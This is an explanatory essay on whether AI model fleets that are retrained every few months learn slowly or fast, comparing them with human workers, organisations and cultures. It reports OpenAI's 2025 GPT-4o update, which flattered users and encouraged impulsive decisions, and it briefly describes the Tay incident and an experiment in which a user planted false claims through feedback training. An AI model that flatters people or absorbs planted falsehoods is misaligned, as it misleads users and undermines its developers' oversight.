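# Whether months-long retraining cycles make AI fleets slow or fast learners

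## How a fleet of AI copies learns, and four measures of its speed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, computer code and other output. Its abilities depend on its weights, numbers set during training that determine how strongly each unit in the network acts on the others. After training, the developer loads the weights onto many servers, and each user interacts with one running copy. All the running copies of one model make up a fleet. They share the same weights, which don't change in response to anything a copy encounters in use. The fleet changes only when the developer trains and releases a new version, which takes months for the largest models. Skeptics conclude that such a fleet learns slowly; others reply that each new version can draw on millions of interactions at once.

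The dispute matters to arguments about AI danger because people have time to find and respond to faults in a system that stays the same for months, but may not have that time if a system gains skill faster than institutions adapt. Safety testing also relies on fixed weights. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a 2026 series of essays, warns that models that keep learning in use would be harder to audit before release and that developers would lose some control over what the models learn.

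### What becomes of one correction

Suppose a copy of a model does a firm's bookkeeping and enters a supplier's refund as income. An accountant tells it that the firm deducts refunds from the cost of the original purchase. The copy records refunds that way for the rest of the session.

That is in-context learning. The correction joins the text in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time, and it shapes every later answer without changing the weights. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens (short chunks of text) for each current Claude model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, puts that at about a dozen novels.

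A model also stores far more detail about each token of its context than about each token of its training text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calculates the difference for Llama 3 70B, an older model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.075 bits of weight for each one. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes with every token of context, some 35 million times as much. This detail lets a model pick up a point from one correction, but it also makes an ever-growing context too expensive to use as a lifelong memory.

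The context is lost when the session ends, so on Wednesday a new session starts from the same weights and may well book the next refund as income again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the gap between what models learn in training and in use, likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. The usual remedy is for the software to save a note, such as "refunds go against the purchase", in a file or database and load it into later sessions. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot remember them. The software engineer Sean Goedecke also cites the film in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, but he does not count such notes as learning. The distinction hardly matters to the pump maker as long as the note loads, but it matters for the fleet because a private note at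 one firm doesn't help the copies elsewhere.

To reach the next version, the correction would have to pass through the retraining cycle, the loop of collecting experience, training on it, and releasing the changed model. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a blog post, outlines one such loop, in which a developer gathers records of its coding agent's successful sessions, adds them to the next model's training examples, and releases that model a month later. According to the post's title, this process is not continual learning, the term for lasting improvement from experience during use without loss of earlier skills.

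The developer may never be free to train on the bookkeeping correction. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether their chats may be used to train future models, but this arrangement does not cover Claude for Work or firms that use the model through its API. Even if the correction did reach the training data, it would be one record among millions. Goedecke suggests that training a model on a single firm's code may do so little because each piece of data is too small a share of the total to change the model much. The correction may also be wrong for other firms, which may have good reason to book refunds differently, so weights shared by every customer are a poor place to keep one firm's rule.

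The result is different if the copy misreads the date format in a popular accounting program and copies at thousands of other firms do the same. The records then show the same error, the right answer is the same everywhere, and the developer has a reason to fix the error. Every copy improves on the day of the next release, including those at firms that never ran into the problem.

### Why developers freeze the weights

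Developers can technically keep training a model after release. Goedecke points out that updating it on what users type would use the same procedure that developers already run before release. He guesses that OpenAI trains continuously in the background and saves checkpoints, which are versions of the weights that it can test and, if they do well, release.

Users get one fixed checkpoint. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name stands for a single snapshot whose weights the company does not update, and an improved version gets a new name. The surrounding systems, such as safety filters and request-routing software, can still change and cause small differences in behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's Jason Clinton describing the same practice for an earlier generation of models, in which the servers all loaded the same file, each time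 "from a frozen pristine copy".

Testing is one reason for this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that passed its tests and should not have. In April 2025 the company retrained GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with several changes, including an added reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The new version did well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April, and the model began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company blamed the combination of changes rather than the thumbs-up reward alone. On 27 April it altered the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and the next day it began to restore the previous version from the old checkpoint,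 which took about 24 hours. If the weights had changed every minute, the testers would have had no fixed model to test. Transformer reports the computer scientist Yejin Choi's warning that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that go on learning after release.

Another reason is that a network can abruptly lose older skills when it trains on new material, because the training shifts the weights that hold those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Developers limit it by mixing old material in with the new, which takes care and computing power. Goedecke expects that a model left to train on its own inputs would get worse over time, since training runs go wrong and people have to step in. Specialists are still working on the problem. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas,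 Schwerin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 24 researchers, describes today's models as better than people in several domains but still fundamentally limited in continuous operation.

Some users also mean harm. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after Twitter users taught it to post abuse. Tampering can also be subtler. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on small models that one ordinary user, using only prompts and ratings, could plant false claims in a model that trains on feedback, and so in the answers everyone gets. A pause between collecting feedback and releasing the updated model gives the developer a chance to catch such material, though some may still get through.

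### Lag, throughput, sample efficiency and yearly gain

People who call a fleet slow or fast may have any of four quantities in mind.

**Lag** is the time between an experience and the moment the fleet behaves differently because of it. Published dates give a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 9 June as its release date. For the successor, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 and 1 September. If *d* is the delay from the end of data collection to release, and *T* is the time from one end of collection to the next, an experience just before the cutoff waits *d* and one just after it waits *T + d*. If experiences arrive evenly, the average wait is *T/2 + d*. With *T* at about five months and *d* at about two, something that happened between the two cutoffs took two to seven months to reach the weights, or four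 and a half on average. These are best cases, because the developer may not train on the experience at all, and user records need filtering first. A new version may also have no newer data, as with Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic's overview shows June 2026 again.

**Throughput** is how much experience a fleet or population gathers per unit of time. It limits how much the developer could learn from use, but is a poor guide to how much the developer does learn. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and complains that hardly any of this work improves the model.

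**Sample efficiency** means how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel grants that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, a round figure that he does not derive. Within a session, the same model may need only one correction, as at the pump maker, so sample efficiency depends on which kind of learning is measured. It also depends on what counts as experience. Patel's example is EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. The program is the more efficient learner if only real play counts, but it plays dozens of simulated steps for every real one, and its advantage shrinks or vanishes when those are included.

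**Skill gained per calendar year** is the result that an employer or regulator would notice. Measuring it requires a test of skill, and the choice of test can change the ranking. For a fleet, it can also include gains that owe little to what earlier copies encountered in use, because the developer used more computing power, wrote better exercises or improved the training method.

An invented example shows how far the four can come apart. A help desk answers customers' queries. One query in a hundred is tricky, and the tricky ones come in 10,000 kinds, all equally common, so that any given kind turns up once in a million queries. Three learners start with no knowledge of any of them:

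| Learner | Lag | Queries per year | Examples needed per kind | Kinds mastered after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk | One day | 5,000 | 1 | About 50 |
| An office of 100 clerks with a shared handbook | Up to a week | 500,000 | 1 | About 3,900 |
| A fleet, retrained every six months | Up to six months | 2 billion | 500 | 10,000 |

The clerk meets 50 tricky queries in the year, nearly all of different kinds, and learns from each one overnight. The office meets 5,000, many of them repeats, so it sees about 39% of the kinds at least once (1 − e^−0.5, for an average of half an encounter per kind). The fleet needs 500 times as many examples as a person, but it meets each kind about 1,000 times in the first half-year, so it masters the whole list at its first release. The fleet has the longest lag and the worst sample efficiency of the three, but the largest gain over the year.

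Small changes to the assumptions overturn this result. If the tricky kinds of query are peculiar to one company, which sends the fleet 500,000 queries a year, each kind turns up about once in two years, so the fleet never collects its 500 examples and the office wins easily. Patel argues similarly that the real products that learn from use, a few of them within hours, learn the same thing from millions of users, while most of what an employee learns is particular to the job. If the right answers change every three months, the fleet's new version arrives with answers that are already out of date. If each kind of query appears only after the learner has mastered the one before, the learning happens in serial rounds, steps that must come one after another because each builds on the last. The fleet gets two of these rounds a year however many copies it runs.

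### A worker, an organisation or a culture

"Faster than people" also needs a comparison group, and at least three are in use.

The natural comparison for a single human worker is one copy in one job. Goedecke writes that an employee grows familiar with the firm's systems and in time becomes an expert on them, whereas a model stays exactly as capable as when its user first tried it. Patel cites the common remark that new employees are not worth their cost for six months or more, and considers whether a model could fit those six months into its context window. Lag and sample efficiency matter most here, because a single job yields little data. Comparing the whole fleet with one worker makes throughput look overwhelming, but an employer learns little from it about whether the copy in the accounts department will improve.

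An organisation is more like a fleet. Its members share what they learn through handbooks, training and conversation, and it loses knowledge when people leave or nobody reads the handbook. Once something has reached a fleet's weights, every copy gets all of it at the same time, including any errors. When OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, the change reached the whole service within two days, whereas a bad habit in a company usually has to spread from person to person, and some people resist it.

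The broadest comparison is with a whole culture, meaning the language, science, law and technique that billions of people build up over generations. A culture changes continuously rather than in releases, and its members try many different things at once, while the copies in a fleet all start from the same habits. Fleets and cultures also learn from each other, because each new model version trains on some of what people have worked out and written down since the last one, and people learn from what models produce. Transformer writes that AI models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. Most of that knowledge came from human writing, and the comparison doesn't measure how fast a fleet adds to it.

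## The two readings of slow retraining, and what each assumes

Both sides accept that the largest models' weights go unchanged for months. They disagree about which lessons retraining can add to the weights, and about how much of the knowledge that jobs require can be added this way. Skeptics think little of it can, while their opponents think the wait is worthwhile because every copy receives the lessons at once.

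### The slow reading

Dwarkesh Patel makes the skeptics' case in some detail. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful. The argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* goes roughly like this:

1. Every job, company and problem is different, so a worker needs to know how one particular organisation fits together, how to cooperate with the people there and what tends to go wrong.
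2. A developer cannot fit all of this into one training run that every customer shares.
3. A model can pick it up within a session, but context is too expensive to hold a whole career.
4. To put a lesson into the weights, the developer has to use gradient updates, small adjustments that each reduce the model's errors on the training examples a little. These work only when very many examples teach the same lesson.
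5. One workplace produces too few examples.

Models will keep missing much of what employees learn on the job until someone finds a way to update their weights from scarce data.

None of these premises involves the months-long cycle. A developer who retrained every night would still have only one day's records from the firm whose accountant corrected the refund, and gradient updates would still need far more than that. Patel attributes the fleet's slowness to poor sample efficiency, which a shorter lag would not fix. His evidence is Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit. It uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions programmers accept. He has not yet seen a product that learns different kinds of things for different users.

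Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* uses an anecdote to explain what he means by local knowledge. At a dinner, a biologist said that part of her work is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one, and that she expected AI to find this hard. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a developer could easily train a model to do it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently. Nobody, he says, will build a separate training pipeline for every laboratory's version of every small task, whereas the biologist can do the work without one.

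Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied to an earlier essay by Patel with *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He points out that employers spend years training some people before their work covers their cost. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency. Hardly any firm has put comparable effort into specialising a model, which may partly explain models' poor results on the job.

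Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning trains a model in much the same way, by having it attempt a task and strengthening whatever led to success. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and he sees models improving at both. If he is right, the fourth premise describes a gap that could close through ordinary progress.

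Patel also argues that reinforcement learning works best when a model can attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, because the developer can then tell which actions made the difference. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and set an agent to work on each copy. A thousand agents can't go through the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect the bots and block them, though a developer with enough labour can build an imitation of the site. Lawsuits, elections and new businesses are harder still, because the outcome may take months or years to arrive and nobody can rerun the case with one action changed. A fleet that handled thousands of lawsuits would produce thousands of outcomes, but they would help it learn less than their number suggests, because each would depend on the facts of the case, the judge and luck as well as the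 model's choices.

#### Does hand-built training show that something is missing?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) draws a skeptical conclusion from how companies now train their models. He compares Llama 2, an older open model, with Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture but performs vastly better. He attributes almost all of the difference to training data that closely matches the skills developers test. Much of this data comes from paid experts. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions, answers and worked reasoning, and engineers build replicas of websites such as Airbnb for the models to practise on. When he wrote, two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

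This reminds Millidge of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that companies built by paying specialists to turn their thinking into program code. He reasons that if developers have to prepare each skill this carefully, the models must still lack the "critical core of learning" that a general intelligence would need. Covering every human skill this way would be very slow and expensive.

Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes holding computing power fixed and training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Patel later published a similar comparison in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. It covers designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and datasets from OpenWebText in 2019, which had 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and better filtered collections of 2025. On what he calls a naive interpretation, better data engineering accounts for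 most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

That supports Millidge's claim about data, but it doesn't show that the core is missing, since people also learn faster from a good textbook. A company would have reason to teach common skills centrally even if its models were superb learners, because teaching a skill once costs less than having every copy work it out again. Patel raises this objection himself and accepts it for tools such as browsers and terminals. The spending is better evidence of a weakness when the skill is narrow. He notes that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so a company that pays for such training probably doesn't expect its models to pick up the skill on their own.

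Millidge's inference would also weaken if practice on many tasks made models better at tasks that nobody had prepared them for. *RLVE* (2025) offers some evidence that it does. It describes a collection of 400 practice environments in which a program can check the answers, and training on more of them consistently improved a model's results in environments left out of the training. But these were tests of reasoning, which is very different from working with one laboratory's slides, and a higher score on an unfamiliar problem doesn't establish that the model would learn an unfamiliar job any faster.

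#### Training a model on its own work

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a model can become wiser by learning from its own output, and a fleet's records consist largely of text the fleet produced.

The simplest case supports him. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and a rival answer 40% of the time. If the developer trains it on a very large sample of those answers, nothing changes, because the model already gives the answers in those proportions. But developers often set the software to favour more likely answers. Suppose it squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The first answer now appears 69% of the time. If the developer trains the model to reproduce that rate and repeats the procedure twice, the figure rises to 84% and then to 96%. The model now gives the first answer almost every time, although it has received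 no evidence that the answer is right.

A developer could do better by letting the model think at length and write up a conclusion, then training it on that conclusion alone. Byrnes concedes that this might work a little. But he expects that some conclusions would be wrong, that training would build these errors into the weights, and that the model would then reason from them to further mistakes.

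The obvious answer to this worry is to check the work before training on it. Agents run code, carry out experiments and hear back from customers, which brings in information the model did not have. These checks work well in programming, where a test passes or fails, but poorly in work where the only judge is the model itself or a user who can't tell a good answer from a pleasing one.

### The fast reading

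The best-known argument on the other side comes from Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, and rests on a difference between computers and brains:

1. Digital hardware can run exactly the same model on many machines, so thousands of identical copies can study thousands of different datasets.
2. Each copy can work out how its own data should change the weights, and all of them can then adopt the average of those changes.
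3. Knowledge in a brain, or in an analog computer that works like one, depends on that particular piece of hardware. A younger learner can acquire it only by imitating an older one, which is slow and painful.

Digital models can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

Steinhardt (2023) used the same premise in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* to estimate that a model's copies in 2030 could together do 2,500 human years of learning in a day.

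The averaging step is simple enough to write down:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here *N* is the number of copies, g₁ is the gradient that the first copy calculates from its data, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If every copy has the same amount of data, the average is exactly what a single copy would have calculated from all the data together. Hinton is therefore right that the copies share what they learn without loss, and they do so without having to explain anything to each other.

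The formula also shows the method's limits. Each step is one serial round, however many copies contribute. With a thousand copies, a lesson that appears in only one copy's data counts for a thousandth of the average. If two firms book refunds in opposite ways and the records don't show which firm follows which rule, their corrections largely cancel out.

The number of bits the copies exchange is a poor measure of their advantage because it doesn't show how much they have learned. For Llama 3 70B, the model in Patel's memory calculation, a full set of changes to its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, comes to about 1.1 trillion bits, whether the copy sending it has studied a library or a single page. The note "refunds go against the purchase" has 31 characters, or about 250 bits as ordinary computer text, yet it is enough to change how another copy books a refund. The only way to find out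 how much the copies have learned is to test them before and after the exchange.

Hinton is also describing models in training. When a developer trains a model, machines in a data centre divide up the material and repeatedly average the changes they calculate. Copies that serve users normally calculate no changes, so what they encounter can enter the average only through the retraining cycle. His phrase "thousands of times more than any one person" fits the breadth of what GPT-4 learned from its training data. The conclusion that a fleet learns quickly from use further assumes that deployment data is plentiful, usable and worth learning from, and skeptics dispute all three assumptions.

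#### Copying and merging

Patel himself wrote one of the boldest statements of the fast reading, *What fully automated firms will look like*, in January 2025. It is about future AI systems that can do basically anything a person can, and he was only 25% sure that it roughly described how firms made up of them would work.

The essay begins with the idea that AIs can be copied. A firm today has to find and train each talented employee, but a firm of AIs could train one excellent engineer at great expense and then run a million copies, each with the full skill and judgement of the original. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together.

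Patel also imagines "mega-Sundar", a central AI named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It sends out specialised copies of itself and merges what they learn from customers, engineers and markets back into itself. He expects this merging to use better methods than averaging, such as written summaries, shared internal representations and direct edits to the weights. Citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he argues that human societies innovate faster when they have more people and when ideas pass between them easily. An AI firm would have a far larger population than any human company and, he supposes, perfect transfer of knowledge within it.

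The copying part of this argument is better supported, since every model release already involves copying. The argument also assumes perfect merging, which would require technology that doesn't yet exist. On the slow reading, current models lack exactly this ability.

More copies may also add less than Patel's essay suggests. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning a great deal and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. How fast the returns fall depends on the work. If a few hundred situations make up nearly all of consulting, a modest fleet will soon have seen them. In scientific research, rare observations may be the valuable ones, and a very large fleet would keep finding more of them.

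#### The company as the learner

A reader's comment under the same essay offers a different reply to the skeptics. It grants that each model learns inefficiently and looks instead at the "corporation-within-a-corporation" that the models could form:

1. The collective can find out which skills its models lack by analysing records of their work and talking to customers.
2. It can then build training for a missing skill, train on it and update the models, after which every copy has the skill.
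3. It might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but it has tens of thousands of copies out gathering data and can decide what they should gather.
4. In future, AI agents could run this process themselves, with the equivalent of thousands of engineers.

Conclusion: the collective learns new skills and jobs faster than people do, even though no single model does.

Millidge takes the hand-built training as a sign that the models can't learn properly, while this commenter takes it as the way the larger system learns. Both can be right, because they are describing different learners. Which of them did the learning may not matter to an employer who wants to know whether software will be able to do a job next year, but it does matter to whether the fleet learns from its own experience. Until AI agents can run the training process, much of a new version's skill comes from the experts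 and engineers the company paid, and a count of the fleet's interactions would not capture their contribution.

The argument depends on how much training each new skill takes and how quickly that amount falls. Supporters point to mathematics and programming, where models took about two years to cover a range of skill that takes students several times as long. These are favourable cases, because a program can check the work and an agent can repeat the task at will. At the other extreme, the commenter concedes that the collective could not learn to win a war this way, because it can't send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars.

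The cycle might also get shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, describes one path in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. Developers would add a round of training every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real jobs, until AI-accelerated research produced something more elegant. This would reduce the lag long before anyone solved the problem of sample efficiency.

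#### A better learner by design

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts much of the skeptics' account of present models. The research organisation agrees that today's methods would need huge amounts of data to automate the whole economy. Its answer is that developers won't be using today's methods:

1. AI will come to match people at AI research and will then improve AI software faster and faster inside data centres, a process known as a software intelligence explosion.
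2. Humans prove that learning from little data is possible, and there are several routes to it, including better training algorithms, longer and richer in-context learning, practice on synthetic data and wholly new designs. Some combination of them will probably work.
3. A learning method that works on digital tasks will probably work on real jobs too.
4. Gathering the data would then take months. If a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of it.

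Conclusion: in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within about a year of the software explosion.

The third premise depends on the difference between a trained model and the method used to train it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm behind such a network, can master either game from scratch. Similarly, engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and the control of robots. Evidence that trained models generalise badly therefore doesn't settle whether a new learning method would also generalise badly.

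Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved over the years, so the second premise is a forecast without a firm trend behind it. It also expects a "paradigm tax" when AI invents new techniques. Models handle current techniques well because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about them. A new technique will have no such literature, and a few papers by its inventor won't make up for that, because models still learn inefficiently. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it. Businesses may also refuse to hand over their data. They might agree to have their records used to train a model that only they can use, but learning would then be slower than if the developer could pool everyone's data.

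Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers will produce a better learner, because they can't learn as well as a child yet would have to solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. He compares this to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. The reader who commented on his essay replies that automated researchers would only have to speed up the usual process of research. If continual learning is ten or twenty years away at the present pace, much faster research could bring it within a few years.

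### Why Patel can argue for both sides

Patel's two sets of arguments are compatible because the slow one is about models that can't move the lessons of one job into their weights, and the fast one is about models that can. In a mid-2025 thread that Mowshowitz quotes, Patel calls the lack of continual learning a huge problem and adds that solving it might set off an intelligence explosion even without further progress in algorithms, because the AI would combine the experience of all its copies.

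His later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sketches how one kind of machine might turn into the other by the end of 2027. A model works alongside someone for a week and builds up a long context of corrections and discoveries. If the person approves of the result, the developer trains the base model, which has not seen that context, to make the same predictions as the model that has. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation. It needs no automatic test of success, and it provides a training signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may provide only one for a whole task. But if the model drew the wrong lesson during the week, the training will copy that mistake into the weights, as Byrnes fears.

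Even if this worked, the fleet would still be limited if Patel is right that most of what a worker learns applies only to one workplace. Merging the lessons of a million workplaces would then give each of them little it could use. Millidge, whose criticism of hand-built training Patel quotes, suggested a partial answer to him in conversation, in which specialised agents keep what they need for their own jobs and a central "hive mind" model learns from all of them. How much the central model gained would depend on how much the jobs had in common. Patel doesn't expect a sudden leap. He thinks that an early form of continual learning will come first, that rival companies will soon copy it, and that reaching the human level may take another five to ten years.

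The table states the main assumptions on each side in a form that evidence could contradict.

| Point in dispute | The slow reading assumes | The fast reading assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How widely users share lessons | Most of what employees learn in their first months helps only in that workplace, so training on other firms' records barely improves a copy's work there. | Most costly errors recur across many firms, so training on pooled records reduces them even at firms that contributed no data. |
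| How good the feedback is | Where no program can check the work, records of use don't reliably separate good actions from bad, and models that train on them keep or worsen their errors. | Corrections, tests and later outcomes are reliable enough that each round of training improves results on work that independent experts grade. |
| How far skills generalise | Models improve little at jobs for which nobody has built training, however many other skills they have practised. | Each added set of skills reduces the training that the next unfamiliar job requires. |
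| Whether sample efficiency stays low | For years to come, changing the weights will take far more examples of a lesson than a person needs, even with AI doing much of the research. | Within a few years, AI-assisted research will produce a method that learns a real job from about as much data as a person needs. |
| What additional copies contribute | After the first few thousand copies in an occupation, more copies add almost nothing to the next version. | Rare cases matter enough that the next version keeps improving as the fleet grows into the millions. |
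| Which human comparison is fair | Employers keep people in jobs where a copy doesn't improve with experience, so the fair comparison is one copy with one worker. | Employers replace people with models that improve only at each release, so the fair comparison is the whole fleet with a firm or profession over the same period. |

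## The human record: how fast people, organisations and cultures learn

Whether several months is a long time for a fleet to take to learn a lesson depends on how much people learn in the same period. A fleet looks fastest when compared with human genes, which pass to a new generation about every 20 years. In that time, a developer that released a new version every three months would release 80. But people also inherit language, tools and methods, which can change many times within one life. Archaeologists, economists and medical researchers have tried to measure how fast these change.

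### How fast culture changes

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, made the first systematic comparison of cultural and biological speed. From the archaeological literature he took 573 rates of change in things people made, such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. To put pots and animals on one scale he used the darwin, a unit from evolutionary biology:

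rate in darwins = |ln(x₂ / x₁)| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size of a feature at the start and end of a period, and Δt is the length of the period in millions of years. Because of the logarithm, the unit measures proportional change. If the walls of a village's pots thicken by 2.2% in a year, they change at about 22,000 darwins.

The cultural rates were higher on average, but Perreault could not compare the averages directly, because in both groups the measured rate falls as the period gets longer. Over a long period, increases and decreases partly cancel out. Many features also have practical limits, such as how thick a pot can be and still be useful, and dividing a limited change by a longer period gives a lower rate. He therefore fitted a line to each group and compared the lines over periods of the same length. In the table, the rows for three months and 20 years are calculated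 from the slopes of his lines, and the others are his own figures.

| Interval | Typical change in technologies | Rate in darwins | Typical change in animal forms | Rate in darwins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 76,000 | 1% | 76,000 |
| Three months | 1.3% | 50,000 | 1.1% | 44,000 |
| One year | 2.2% | 22,000 | 1.4% | 15,000 |
| 20 years | 7.6% | 3,700 | 2.8% | 1,400 |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 350 | 6% | 61 |

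Cultural rates of change rise relative to biological ones as the interval grows. For judging a fleet, though, it matters more that the rates within each column fall. Twenty years is 80 times as long as three months, but the typical change in a technology is only about six times as large, so the rate over three months is about 14 times the rate over 20 years for the same kinds of object. Someone who measured a fleet over one three-month cycle and human culture over one 20-year generation could therefore find the fleet 14 times faster even if both were changing in exactly the same way.

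Measurement error can also make evolution look faster over short intervals. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, examined five biological datasets with this pattern. The error in measuring a bone doesn't depend on the time between it and the next one, so dividing by a short time turns the error into a high rate. To test this, they shuffled the amounts of change at random among the intervals, which destroys any real relation between the two. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, compared with 85.6% for curves fitted to the shuffled data.

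O'Meara and Beaulieu did not study Perreault's artefacts, but the arithmetic applies to any rate. Suppose a test of an AI model's skill has an error of two points. Between releases three months apart, that error alone can look like progress of eight points a year, whereas over 20 years it would come to a tenth of a point a year. O'Meara and Beaulieu favour methods that keep the intervals equal. Comparing a fleet with a profession in this way would mean giving both the same test at the start and end of the same period, which would preferably cover several releases.

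A later study by the biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues, described in Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, challenges Perreault's conclusion that culture changes faster than biology. The team tracked traits of 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles, each over roughly half a century. The traits changed about as fast as the bodies of Darwin's finches and three other animals that biologists had watched in the hope of seeing evolution happen. Loud guitars, for example, go out of fashion and come back without people forgetting how to play them. Leroi's team attributed the disagreement with Perreault to differences in method and choice of animals, and accepted that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms.

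The archaeological record probably also hides some fast change. When a style changes suddenly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the residents changed their habits or other people moved in, so Perreault thinks his sample may lack the quickest cases. *Time averaging slows down rates of change* (2018) adds that excavated layers often mix objects of different dates, which makes change look slower than it was. Claims that technology has sped up since early prehistory face similar problems. In *Are Changes in Rates of Technological Change Robust to Error?*, Paige and Perreault (2023) found that apparent shifts in pace became much less certain once they allowed for such biases.

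A darwin also measures change of any kind. Pots may get thicker because potters found a better method or because tastes changed. These rates are a guide to how fast a society's habits change, but they can't show how fast it gains skill.

### Who learns from whom

Researchers distinguish three ways people pass on knowledge. In vertical transmission, children learn from their parents. In oblique transmission, they learn from other adults, such as teachers, and in horizontal transmission, people learn from others of their own generation. Only vertical transmission requires a new generation of learners, which takes 20 years.

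Societies use these routes in different proportions. *The life history of learning* reports that children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, learned mostly from their parents, especially before the age of 12. The children of neighbouring farmers learned mostly from peers and other adults, and began to do so at a much younger age. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* recorded who children in southern Ethiopia learned from during two-hour observations. Nyangatom children, whose herding society has a strict age hierarchy, were more likely to learn from parents and other adults than Koygu hunter-gatherer children were. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* links the choice of route to the environment. Parents' knowledge serves children well while conditions are stable, but learning from peers spreads information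 faster when conditions change.

How fast knowledge spreads also depends on what kind it is. *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society* distinguishes skills that take time and effort to learn, such as foraging techniques, from practical news, such as where to find food. A forager can tell another where the fruit is in one sentence, but teaching the skill of finding it takes far longer. An AI fleet stores such news in saved notes and skills in its weights.

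The board game Go offers a good example of knowledge spreading among adults. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how a reply at the eighth move of one opening vanished from professional play soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996. The move had been growing in popularity for about a decade and had a respectable record of wins. News of a technique could travel within days long before the internet, because in the decades before 1945 newspapers were already printing tournament games the week they were played.

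*Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* calls this kind of influence, in which one person reaches a large audience, "one-to-many" and associates it with rapid cultural change. A new set of weights is an extreme form of it, because no copy of the model can ignore the change, whereas a stubborn professional could have ignored Go Seigen.

A culture can go unchanged for centuries even when ideas can spread through it quickly. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. People tend to conform, and groups may punish those who depart from custom, so the speed at which news can travel sets only an upper limit on how quickly a society will act on it.

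### Lags in jobs, professions and economies

The six months that Patel mentioned is a rule of thumb for how long a new employee takes to produce work that covers its cost. That time depends on the wage and the difficulty of the job as well as on learning. The lag between receiving a correction and using it is much shorter. A bookkeeper who hears the accountant's correction can apply it to the next refund. Becoming productive takes months because the job contains so many separate things to learn.

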